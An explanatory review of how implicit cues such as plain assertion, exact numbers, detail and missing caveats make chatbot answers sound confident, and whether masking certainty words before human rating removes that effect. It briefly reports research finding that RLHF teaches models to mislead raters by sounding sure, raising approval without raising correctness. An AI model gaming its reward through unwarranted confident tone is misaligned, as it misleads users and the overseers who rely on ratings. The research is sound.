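# Implicit confidence signals that remain after certainty phrases are removed

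## What are explicit and implicit signals of confidence?

An implicit confidence signal is any feature of a text, other than an explicit statement of certainty or doubt, that leads a reader to infer that the writer is sure. Exact dates, extensive detail and unqualified statements can all have this effect. These signals matter in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train the models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and people tend to approve answers that sound sure.

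One proposed remedy is masking, or altering or hiding features of an answer before a person judges it. The simplest mask deletes words such as "definitely" and "probably", in the hope that the person will judge the claim and not the tone. This can work only if those words create most of the impression of certainty.

### How ratings feed training

A rater is a person who scores or compares model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale, for example, runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Other interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or a thumbs up or down. Before training, developers commonly reduce each comparison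 to which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected, which discards much of this detail.

Those records train a reward model, a second model whose output is a single score for each answer. The standard version borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

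Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula has no term for truth. Suppose two answers make the same claim and differ only in tone, and raters choose the surer-sounding one 60 times in 100. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of the surer tone, and the chatbot can gain that much without becoming more accurate. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct, only better than the alternative the rater saw.

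*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: correctness, which developers want but which takes experts without a time limit to establish; the rating an ordinary person gives under a time limit; and the learned reward, which approximates that rating. Any weakness in the raters passes into the reward. In the paper's experiments, on models that are now several generations old, RLHF substantially raised human approval but barely improved correctness.

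Lambert's September 2026 edition describes wide use of preference labels from other models as well as human raters, and he notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the exact mix. Those laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the habits of human raters still matter.

### Why raters fall back on how sure an answer sounds

Most raters work in less than ideal conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. The raters Wen and colleagues recruited had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Raters who don't know the subject and don't have time to look it up need some basis for judgment other than checking the claim.

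In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) draw on work by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber to argue that listeners guard against misinformation by weighing the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content. People increasingly ask chatbots about things they do not know, so they often lack the background to judge the content. They are then likely to rely on their judgment of the source, and much of their evidence about the source is how it talks.

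Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the rule of thumb that knowing the answer makes a speaker sound sure, and that sounding sure persuades listeners. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested it in three experiments in which pairs of participants with common interests made decisions for money. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers cite a game-theory proof that people end up believing the right answers if everyone expresses confidence in proportion to how sure they are and is swayed in proportion to the confidence they hear.

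Two people who both gain from the right answer have good reason to express confidence in proportion to what they know. RLHF does not create this incentive when raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because they then reward a more confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

One result from the same experiments bears directly on masking. The heuristic worked much the same whether participants typed messages or met face to face, which suggests that words carry most of the signal. Yet the discussion in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* also reports that whoever suggested an answer first tended to persuade the other, with strong evidence or weak. Speaking first involves no word for certainty at all. (With chatbots the effect of speed may run the other way: Lambert remarks that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast.)

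How far raters reward certainty itself is less clear than is usually suggested. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined several preference datasets and found that raters disfavoured phrases of doubt but had no special liking for phrases of certainty.

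### Explicit markers and what remains without them

Explicit markers of confidence are either boosters, which express certainty ("definitely", "undoubtedly", "I am certain"), or hedges, which express doubt ("probably", "perhaps", "I think"). A list of phrases to delete can cover only these explicit markers. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 76 boosters and 105 hedges, which they call strengtheners and weakeners, in the output of nine models.

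A plain statement is a declarative sentence with no explicit marker. Participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain statements about as readily as on boosters, which suggests that a plain statement is not a neutral midpoint between a booster and a hedge.

A reader can notice two other features, caveats and grain, even without a marker. A caveat states a limit, a condition or a gap in the evidence. It does not need a hedge, as in "No ticket records survive." Grain is how finely a claim divides the possibilities, so "1847" has a finer grain than "the 1840s".

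An invented answer shows how these features combine. Someone asks a chatbot about the history of a bridge and receives this:

"The bridge definitely opened in 1847 and carried 12,400 passengers in its first week."

A mask for explicit markers finds one word to delete. The rater then reads: "The bridge opened in 1847 and carried 12,400 passengers in its first week." A good deal still suggests that the writer knows:

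- The assertion is flat. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a speaker who asserts "Mo will pass the exam" already expresses some confidence that Mo will pass, with no adverb to help.
- The year is exact, where a less certain writer might have given a decade.
- So is the count, or nearly. Listeners generally take round numbers as approximations and other numbers as precise, as Ulmer and colleagues note. A figure of 12,400 is itself probably rounded to the nearest hundred, but it is fine enough to make a reader picture somebody counting tickets.
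- The passenger figure is an added detail. A writer who can supply the traffic of the first week seems to have a source open on the desk.
- There is no caveat, and a reader may take the silence to mean that the evidence has no gaps.

Five candidate signals remain after the certainty phrases are removed. It takes experiments to show whether readers infer confidence from them, and how strongly.

### Three kinds of confidence

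The "confidence" of an answer can mean three things. Internal confidence is the probability that the model's computations assign to the answer. Perceived confidence is how sure a reader takes the writer or model to be. Warranted confidence is how sure anyone should be, given the available evidence. Researchers cannot measure warranted confidence from a single answer, so they usually substitute how often answers of the same kind are right.

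Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a made-up multiple-choice question to show how a model's confidence in an answer can differ from a reader's. The correct answer is A, but the model's token probabilities give C a confidence of 0.46. A person who reads the model's explanation without seeing the probabilities puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

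They asked people how likely the answer was to be correct, not how sure it sounded, so their measure differs slightly from perceived confidence in the strict sense. A reader can think an answer sounds very sure and still doubt that it is correct.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, tested whether the assertiveness of a model's explanations matches its internal certainty. A model judged political statements true or false and explained each verdict, and 467 people in the United States rated how assertive the explanations were. The ratings were only weakly related to the model's certainty, with a rank correlation of 0.145, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The researchers had instructed a model to write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, so some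 of the variation in tone came from those instructions rather than the model's certainty. The correlation was still weak among the unaltered explanations, at 0.194, and in a separate comparison that used an automatic scorer instead of human raters, at 0.3.

Internal confidence is also hard to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues prompted the model for an uncertainty score and then corrected the scores statistically, while Steyvers and colleagues used token probabilities. The two methods may disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence models report with the confidence implied by their raw output scores, and finds larger gaps in models trained to follow instructions.

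Internal confidence may also be unjustified. If exactly one of four options is right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the average totals always exceeded 100%. They ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the answer appeared to come from the user, and from roughly 198% to 315% when it appeared to be the model's own. So even if a mask made perceived confidence match internal confidence perfectly, the rater could still trust the answer too much.

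Researchers compare these quantities with the facts by two standards, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated or perceived confidence and the actual rate of being right. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average level of trust. A rater who sees 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and gives each a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model's confidence signal is well calibrated, yet cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Similarly, if masking only made raters warier of every answer, that would not be enough, since they would still have to pick out the wrong ones.

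### Manner and content

"Definitely" and "1847" both make the bridge answer sound sure. Deleting "definitely" doesn't change when the sentence is true, because the booster is only part of the manner of the answer. The year is part of what the answer claims, so replacing "1847" with "the 1840s" does change when the sentence is true. If the bridge opened in 1843, the original sentence is false and the new one is true.

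Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) explain in *Navigating the Grey Area* that linguists have long divided hedges in a similar way. Approximators, such as "about" and "approximately", weaken the content of a claim. Plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "I believe", weaken only the speaker's commitment to it. "I think it carried 12,400 passengers" gives an exact number with less commitment. "It carried about 12,400 passengers" is a looser claim, which a true count of 12,350 would satisfy. A deletion list that includes both "I think" and "about" will change the tone of the first sentence and the claim in the second.

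Several cases are hard to classify. Evidential markers, which name the source of a piece of information ("According to Wikipedia"), can strengthen or weaken a statement, and they also give the rater something to check. A caveat such as "No ticket records survive" leaves the claim beside it unchanged but adds another, which may be false even if the passenger figure is right. The passenger figure is content, since it can be wrong when the year is right, but including it unasked seems more like a matter of manner. A flat assertion has no certainty phrase to delete, so any replacement has to add words that the model did not produce.

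A developer can therefore remove signals of manner without changing the claim the rater judges, but removing signals of content changes the claim itself. It also isn't obvious that content should be removed, even where it makes an answer sound surer, because specific detail is sometimes justified. If a model has the opening date from a reliable record, for example, it is reasonable for the answer to give the year and for the rater to count that in its favour.

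## How confident does a plain statement sound?

Theories of conversation give reasons to doubt that deleting "definitely" from "The bridge definitely opened in 1847" makes the statement sound less confident. In several experiments, more people judged the plain version to be the more confident of the two.

### Why an unmarked assertion sounds sure

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. A listener who hears "The bridge opened in 1847" can therefore infer that the speaker has adequate evidence for the date. A cooperative speaker with thin evidence would have added "I think" or said nothing.

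Another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, proposes the stricter rule that one should assert only what one knows. On this view, anyone who states something flatly presents themselves as knowing it. That would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to a plain statement, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing anything.

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are telling the truth unless something makes them suspicious. If so, a listener can believe a plain statement without any added assurance and without reasoning about the speaker's evidence.

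All three accounts imply that a plain statement sounds fairly sure, but they don't settle whether adding the word "certain" would make it sound surer. The obvious prediction is that it would. "Certain" sits at the top of the usual scales of probability words, close to 100%, while an unqualified statement could be anything from an opinion to an established fact. The confidence heuristic supports the same prediction, since a speaker who claims certainty is openly displaying confidence.

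Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, also set out the opposite prediction, that adding "I am certain" makes a statement sound less certain. People don't normally say "I am certain it is raining" unless somebody disputes it, so a listener who hears "certain" may suspect a dispute. The word also draws attention to the speaker's judgment. "I am certain it is three o'clock" describes a state of mind, which might be mistaken, rather than just the time.

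### Does saying "certain" help?

Teigen and Juanchich tested the two predictions in nine online studies with a reported 2,784 participants. In the first, participants imagined two men in a pub giving driving distances. Alfred said that one town was 50 miles away, and Bruno said "I am certain" that another town was 50 miles away. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% chose Alfred. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 18 (p = .055), so the result was only suggestive. When Bruno said that he was *not* certain, 94% chose Alfred.

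The second study repeated the comparison with more people hearing "I am certain", and again 58% chose Alfred (p = .012). This modest majority came mainly from people who saw a difference between the two forms. Before learning about Alfred and Bruno, participants had judged whether a doctor who says "I am certain that the child will recover in two days" means the same as one who leaves out "I am certain that". In the first study, 75% of those who thought the meanings differed chose Alfred, compared with 46% of those who thought they were the same.

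Two items in the second study had the opposite result. Both involved experts making predictions and used the impersonal "it is certain". When two climate scientists forecast a rise in sea level, 212 participants found the one who said "it is certain" more trustworthy, and 111 chose the one who made a plain forecast. When two political scientists predicted election winners, 70% of participants thought the one who said "it is certain" was more likely to be right.

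The researchers then swapped the phrases. With "I am certain" in place of "it is certain", the sea-level result reversed, and 175 people trusted the plain forecast more while 124 trusted the certain one more. The election result reversed too, with 58% favouring the plain prediction. The personal "I" seems to reduce trust somewhat, perhaps because it suggests that somebody else would disagree. It can't be the whole explanation, because Alfred kept his 58% when Bruno switched to "it is certain".

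A weakness of these comparisons is that participants saw both versions side by side and may have decided that the speaker who left out "certain" did so for a reason. In the fourth study, each participant therefore saw only one version of each statement and rated whether they would accept it as a fact or want it checked. For plain statements, 64.7% of ratings were on the "need not be checked" side, compared with 42.7% for the same statements with a certainty word.

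The fourth study is probably the closest to a rater's work, because a rater with limited time has to decide which claims to look up. The largest effect came from "Jack surely owns two cars", perhaps partly because English speakers use "surely" when they are guessing. But "definitely" had a smaller effect in the same direction. On a four-point scale where 4 means a claim needs no checking, "Clara is 40 years old" averaged 3.18 and "Clara is definitely 40 years old" averaged 2.70. A mask that deleted "definitely" could therefore make a rater less inclined to check the claim.

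The fifth study hints at the reason. Jack and Jill wake in the night, Jack asks the time, and Jill answers. Participants judged whether she had checked or guessed. When she said "It is three o'clock", 70% thought she had checked, compared with 38% for "It is certainly three o'clock" and about 28% for "I am certain it is three o'clock". Dialogues about water temperature and the alcohol in a local drink gave a similar pattern, except that "it is certain" scored slightly higher than the plain form for the drink (58% against 54%).

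Speakers appear to behave as these listeners expect. Teigen and Juanchich asked 25 students to play Jill. Twenty would use the plain form if they had a watch to look at, and 19 would say "I am certain it is three o'clock" if they did not. A plain statement from a person may therefore be evidence that the speaker has looked. The same may not hold for a chatbot, which can produce a plain sentence whether or not it has consulted anything.

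When a number was described as certain, many participants read it as a minimum. In the sixth study, they chose between two plans for rescuing 600 people. Among those who chose a plan under which "200 people will be saved", 9% thought that it might save anywhere from 200 to 600. When the statement began with "it is certain that", 38.5% thought so. The seventh study found the same shift. Deleting a booster can therefore change how readers interpret a quantity, from "at least 200" to "exactly 200", even though in principle it should leave the claim unchanged.

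The last two studies used forecasts by climate scientists. In the eighth, participants read headlines that either reported a forecast plainly or added that the scientists were certain, and they rated the plain forecasts as resting more on objective evidence. For a forecast of rainfall in Africa, attributed to a single scientist, the plain version averaged 69.7 out of 100 and the "certain" version 59.6. In the ninth, "I am certain" again scored lowest, while the plain form and "it is certain" scored about the same. Most of the differences in that study were small enough to be due to chance.

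The nine studies do not show that plain statements always sound surer than statements that claim certainty. Saying "It is certain" can make an expert sound surer about the future, where listeners expect doubt. For the facts people usually ask chatbots for, such as dates and distances, claiming certainty more often made no difference or made the statement sound less sure. All the speakers in these studies were human, and people might read the same words differently when they come from a machine.

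### Do people rely on a chatbot's plain answers?

Zhou and colleagues tested this in late 2023, using openings taken from the output of models available that year. Twenty-five participants in the United States each saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries, each with the start of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. The reply might begin "I'm certain it's…", "Maybe it's…" or just "The answer is…", but it never included the answer. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. The researchers picked countries whose capitals few people know, so that participants would have to judge mostly by the wording.

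Participants relied on plain openings 86.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for boosters and only 9.5% for hedges. This puts plain openings almost at the top of a scale from doubt to certainty. The openings they relied on about half the time, which might count as neutral, were mild hedges such as "I would say it's" and "It seems likely it's", both at 52%.

The experiment was too small for the three-point difference between plain openings and boosters to mean much. Raters also saw nothing after the opening. This isolated the effect of the wording, but that effect could shrink once a reader sees an answer that looks wrong.

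In the same group's follow-up, *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) left out plain statements on the grounds that people rarely override them, so they reveal little. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) came closest to repeating this comparison in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They took phrases from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and wrote plain openings by hand. For each of several languages, they recruited 45 bilingual participants, who answered questions in both English and that language.

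Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on boosters. Reliance on English boosters was lower than before, at 66%, but it is hard to say why because both the phrases and the participants had changed. Reliance on boosters also varied by language, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, and people relied on plain statements somewhat less in French and German than in English. The finding that people rely heavily on plain statements has therefore held up with a different model and different participants, but the exact percentages cannot be assumed to carry over to current chatbots or to raters in other languages.

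Some researchers assume that a plain statement expresses certainty. The controlled stories in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) use "is" for certainty and "might" for uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the scorer to give a sentence with no hedge a confidence score close to 100. With such a prompt, deleting a booster will change an automatic scorer's ratings little, but only because the prompt already requires a high score for plain statements.

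*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares hedged, neutral and confident explanations, but its "neutral" explanations contain mild hedges such as "likely" and "suggests". An experiment of this design can show that replacing "likely" with "definitely" raises trust, but not what happens when a mask deletes "definitely" without replacing it.

### Deleting a hedge and deleting a booster

The table gives rough estimates, based on the reliance rates from Zhou and colleagues, of how reliance would change if a mask replaced each opening with a plain one.

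| Opening before masking | Relied on before | Relied on if plain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe it's" | 16% | 86% | +70 |
| "I think it's" | 44% | 86% | +42 |
| "I believe it's" | 64% | 86% | +22 |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% | 86% | +2 |
| "It's definitely" | 96% | 86% | −10 |

These are differences between openings, since no participant saw the same opening before and after a deletion. With 25 participants, a ten-point drop is only two or three people. Still, deleting a hedge sharply raises an answer's apparent confidence, while deleting a booster may lower it a little, leave it unchanged or, if Teigen and Juanchich are right about everyday facts, raise it.

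Masking can make a hedged answer sound as confident as a boosted one. Whether this defeats the purpose of the mask depends partly on the rating task. Suppose a rater compares two answers, one opening with a typical hedge and the other with a typical booster. Before masking, their reliance rates differ by about 80 points. After masking, both answers are plain and the gap disappears. If the developer records only which answer the rater chose, the mask has removed that particular advantage for the surer-sounding answer. If the rater instead scores each answer from 1 to 5, the hedged answer now benefits from sounding as confident as the other, and neither has been brought down to a neutral tone.

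Even in the paired comparison, masking a hedge can remove useful information, because the hedge may have been warranted. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on four-option exam questions, 53% of the answers with boosters were right, against 32% of those with hedges. (Guessing would get 25%.) The answers with boosters were badly overconfident, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was informative, and masking the certainty phrases would have hidden it.

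The markers are more informative in some models than in others. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used boosters, while two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever markers they used. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models and scored how confident their wording sounded. One of its measures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% if the wording carries no information about correctness.

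On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, that chance was 76% for GPT-5 mini and 47% for gpt-oss-120b when the researchers simply asked the question. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the figures to 81% and 56%. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so refusals account for part of these results, and a mask for certainty phrases might not remove them. Deleting hedges would lose almost no useful information for a model like gpt-oss-120b in its default style, but it would make the rater's job harder for a model that hedges more selectively.

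In another part of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme case in which Marvin attached boosters only to right answers and hedges only to wrong ones, and they told participants after each round how they had done. Participants mostly did not know the capitals, but they still made the right choice 97% of the time. If a mask had turned every answer into a plain statement, they would have had almost nothing to base their choices on.

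Deleting hedges also affects raters who know the truth. In the first pub study, some participants learned that the real distances were 40 or 60 miles, so both speakers were wrong by ten miles. They rated Alfred's plain "50 miles" at 2.3 on a scale from completely wrong (1) to completely right (7). When Bruno gave the same figure but said he was not certain, they rated him at 5.3. Saying "I am certain" did not raise the rating in this way. So if a mask deletes "I'm not certain" from a mistaken answer, a well-informed rater may mark it down more heavily, giving the model less credit for having expressed doubt.

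### What missing caveats suggest

The same problem arises across a whole answer. A reader may take the lack of caveats as a sign that the evidence has no gaps, but the strength of that inference depends on how likely the writer was to mention a gap.

Suppose a reader thinks a speaker is 50% likely to know the answer, and speakers who know never add a caveat. If speakers who don't know add a caveat 80% of the time, a statement without one raises the probability that the speaker knows to 83%. If they add one only 5% of the time, the probability rises to just 51%.

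The chatbots of 2023 look more like the second case. When Zhou and colleagues asked them questions without asking them to express certainty, no more than about 5% of the answers contained an explicit marker of certainty or uncertainty. The lack of a marker is therefore very little evidence of whether such a model's answer is correct, but readers who interpret it as they would in a person's answer will still treat it as informative.

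According to Teigen and Juanchich, Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in experiments that putting uncertainty about an estimate into words lowered people's trust in the estimate but not in its source. If the same holds for chatbots, a caveat makes a chatbot's claim less persuasive but does little harm to the chatbot's reputation. People rating single answers would then tend to give lower scores to answers with caveats, because they are judging the claim rather than the chatbot.

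Expressing uncertainty does not always reduce trust. According to Rathi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. Tao and colleagues cite that paper and one by Kim and colleagues (2024) as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy on the task. A reliable caveat appears where the answer is weak, so it helps readers decide what to check. Readers would soon ignore caveats if every answer had one.

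Readers may discount hedges more in Japanese, where hedging is more common than in English. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express its certainty, it hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

Readers also judge a statement by the others around it. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues built two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One agent mixed these with boosters and the other with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when the usually certain agent used them. The agents gave a series of short replies, so the result may not transfer exactly to sentences within one answer. But it suggests that a caveat about the passenger figure in the bridge answer could make the unqualified opening date look more secure by contrast. Without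 the caveat, the two claims look equally well supported.

A caveat can itself sound confident, which makes its effect harder to measure. Tao and colleagues asked online workers to score expressions of confidence from 0 to 100 and told them to give 0 when the model declined to answer, but some gave 100. Their scores were partly reasonable, since a response can express certainty that the answer is unknown. Raters may therefore answer a question such as "How confident does this answer sound?" differently depending on whether they are thinking of the claim or of the statement about its limits.

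One possible remedy is to tell raters that the interface has removed expressions of doubt. Teigen and Juanchich suspect that the extra meanings they found arise mainly when speakers can choose whether to mention certainty. A rater who knows that the model had no such choice has less reason to infer anything from the missing phrases. But if Levine is right that people accept plain statements by default, without first working out why the speaker expressed no doubt, such a notice may have little effect.

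## How much perceived certainty do word lists miss?

A mask that deletes certainty phrases depends on a list of them. Researchers have long used similar lists to measure how certain a text sounds, and some have compared those measurements with people's ratings. The comparisons give a rough idea of how much perceived certainty a mask would leave behind.

### How a word-list detector works

A word-list detector searches a text for each entry on a list of hedges, and sometimes boosters. It returns a count or a weighted sum, in which "perhaps" might lower the score more than "probably". Words not on the list don't affect the result. The method is fast and takes little compute, and anyone can check why a sentence got its score.

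A word list also predictably misses doubt that a sentence expresses through its content, without a hedge. "Historians disagree about the opening date" casts plenty of doubt on the date, but none of its words belongs on a list of hedges. "No ticket records survive", the caveat from the bridge example, would also score zero.

Other words express doubt or certainty only in some contexts. "About" is a hedge in "about 12,400 passengers" but not in "a book about bridges". "Certain" is a booster in "I am certain", part of a hedge in "I am not certain", and neither in "a certain engineer". A longer list catches more hedges but also flags more words that aren't hedges.

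A count of listed words doesn't show which claim a hedge applies to. "The bridge opened in 1847 and perhaps carried 12,400 passengers" contains one hedge, but most readers would take the year as settled. A count also gives the same score to every sentence without a listed word, however exact or detailed the sentence is.

### Hedges and perceived certainty in science writing

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) compared a hedge list with human judgment. They gathered about 2,200 candidate scientific findings, half from news stories and half from paper abstracts. Annotators who often read science rated how certain each finding seemed on a six-point scale. After removing sentences that were not really findings, the researchers had 1,551 rated findings. The annotators had trained together and agreed fairly well, with a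 Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Findings with more hedges seemed less certain, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.55. The hedge count therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in ratings (0.55 squared). The other 70% can't all come from implicit confidence signals, because some of it comes from disagreement between annotators and some from openly stated doubt that the list missed.

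The finding "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no listed hedge, yet it scored 1.5, the same as a sentence about Alzheimer's disease with three hedges. Another finding, a recommendation for how to characterise liquid-repellent surfaces, scored 4.0 despite containing four listed hedges: "apparent" twice, "should" once and "rather" once. But "apparent contact angle" is a technical term, "should" introduces the recommendation, and "rather" is part of "rather than". Masking the listed words would garble this finding and leave "Further research is necessary" unchanged.

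Pei and Jurgens also tried to predict the ratings of findings they had held back from training. Predictions from a regression on the frequency of each hedge word had almost no correlation with the actual ratings (−0.02). SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific text, reached a correlation of 0.63 after further training on the other rated findings.

Hedges correlate with certainty at 0.55 but predict nothing in the regression, which was a harder test. The correlation uses only the total number of hedges and describes findings the researchers had already rated. They had also chosen the first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge, which made the count vary more. The regression involved estimating a separate weight for every hedge word from little more than a thousand findings, then predicting ratings for new ones, including a random sample in which hedges were less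 common.

If 90 out of 100 new findings contain no listed hedge, the regression gives all 90 the same score, however widely people's ratings of them vary. Pei and Jurgens mainly attribute the failure to this shortage of hedges.

The scarcity of hedges in the random sample probably doesn't fully explain the correlation of −0.02. The correlation was the same on the full test set, which included some findings from the samples with more hedges. A regression on all words and short phrases, including hedges, reached 0.55 on that test set and 0.44 on the random sample. The −0.02 is therefore evidence about one regression more than about hedges in general. The success of the models that used the whole text is better evidence that readers respond to more than hedges.

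### Uncertain about what?

The annotators also recorded whether each finding expressed certainty or uncertainty about any of six aspects. The examples below, from Pei and Jurgens, all express uncertainty.

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | "approximately 250 individuals participated in this study" |
| Extent | "mainly composed of agate" |
| Probability | "This medicine could possibly cure cancer" |
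| Condition | "Cancer could be cured if the medicine can be made shelf-stable" |
| Framing | "We suspect A has effects on B" |
| Suggestion | "Patients probably need more medicine to cure this disease" |

Findings seemed much less certain overall when they expressed uncertainty about probability or a suggestion, but only slightly less certain when the uncertainty was about a number or an extent. For example, one finding was that Arctic sea ice was shrinking by "nearly 13 percent per decade". The annotators marked it as uncertain about number and extent but certain about probability, since a reader can doubt the exact rate without doubting the decline.

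If the same applies to chatbot answers, replacing an exact figure with an approximate one may not make the whole answer sound much less sure. But this comparison was between different findings, so experiments that change only a number's precision are a better test.

The annotators marked fewer than 10% of conditions as uncertain, although earlier linguistic research had classed conditions as a type of uncertainty. A caveat that limits when a claim applies may therefore do little to make the claim sound doubtful.

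### Scorers trained on human ratings

A scorer trained on people's ratings of whole texts can, in principle, pick up cues that no word list contains. Ghafouri and colleagues built one from 800 texts, 160 from each of five sources: arguments from a study of persuasion by the AI company Anthropic, newspaper readers' comments, Reddit debates, a Llama model's explanations of political claims, and findings from Pei and Jurgens. Fourteen coders rated the texts for assertiveness from 0 to 10. The correlation between each coder's ratings and the average ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

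The best scorer in the original tests was a version of GPT-4o trained on these ratings. Its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which used a categorized list of certainty words.

A scorer trained on a single kind of text was much less accurate on other kinds. The SciBERT scorer from Pei and Jurgens had an error of 0.83 on scientific findings but between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other four sources. When Ghafouri and colleagues trained GPT-4o on four sources and tested it on the fifth, its error averaged about 1.08. In tests they added in March 2025, a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters had a lower error, about 0.87.

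The team's survey of 467 people, who rated original and reworded explanations, gives a separate check. Across all the explanations, the GPT-4o scorer's rankings matched people's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.593. Within each version, the match was weaker:

- Among the original explanations, it was 0.400.
- Among the more assertive versions, it was 0.372.
- Among the less assertive versions, it was 0.048, which is practically no relationship.

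Some drop within versions is normal, because explanations in the same version differ less from each other. But much of the overall agreement came from contrasts the researchers created by asking for "definitive language" in one version and "uncertain language" in another. Masking would remove these contrasts, so the correlations within versions better indicate how well the scorer would rank masked answers.

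The researchers had also asked for each rewrite to keep all the supporting evidence and roughly the original length. This helped isolate the effect of tone, but comparing the versions therefore cannot show whether people treat length or detail as signs of confidence.

Some scores in the paper's appendix are puzzling. A text that calls its position "the undeniable truth" scored 0.42 out of 1. Another, which contains "did indeed" and "the fact remains", scored 0.0. These may be misprints, since the heading above the second text describes it as highly assertive.

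Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters pairs of answers with matching assertiveness scores, so that tone cannot sway the choice. This would control only for the signals that the scorer detects. An answer that gives an exact date could score the same as one that gives a decade, and the rater might still find the exact one more confident.

### Scorers that follow a prompt

Another approach is to describe the task to a general-purpose model and ask it for a score. Tao and colleagues reprint one such prompt, in which Yona and colleagues (2024) ask the model to split an answer into separate claims and estimate, from the answer alone, how likely each is to be true. Splitting the answer avoids one problem with counting, because a hedge about the passenger figure no longer lowers the score for the opening year.

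The prompt also calls for "special attention to the usage of any hedging modifiers", but one of its worked examples goes beyond hedge words. The answer in that example places an event in "either the first or second episode" of a television season, and this is treated as two claims, each with a score of 0.5. But an answer that named only the season would probably count as a single unhedged claim and get a high score, even though it is less specific.

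The rule in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that unhedged sentences score close to 100 creates a more obvious blind spot. The prompt applies the same rule to "a succinct, decisive short answer". Consider two plain answers about the bridge:

- "The bridge opened in 1847 and carried 12,400 passengers in its first week."
- "The bridge opened in the 1840s and was busy at first."

A model that follows the instructions will score both close to 100, so if readers find the exact version more confident, the scores will barely show the difference. Someone using this scorer to check a mask could wrongly conclude that the mask had equalised the two answers when it had only removed the hedges.

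The scorers also treat refusals inconsistently. Yona and colleagues' prompt gives answers that avoid the question a score of 1, the maximum, whereas Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give refusals 0. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* calls for a high score if the answer firmly states that there is not enough information but a low score if it abstains, although many answers do both.

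### What the human checks cover

These scorers agree with people to some extent, but mostly on texts that contain hedges. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as scorers, with several prompts. In one test, they inserted a hedge into each of 300 short answers and compared the scores with how decisive people had found those hedges in an earlier survey. The best combination of model and prompt reached a correlation of 0.665, compared with 0.210 for Yona and colleagues' original method.

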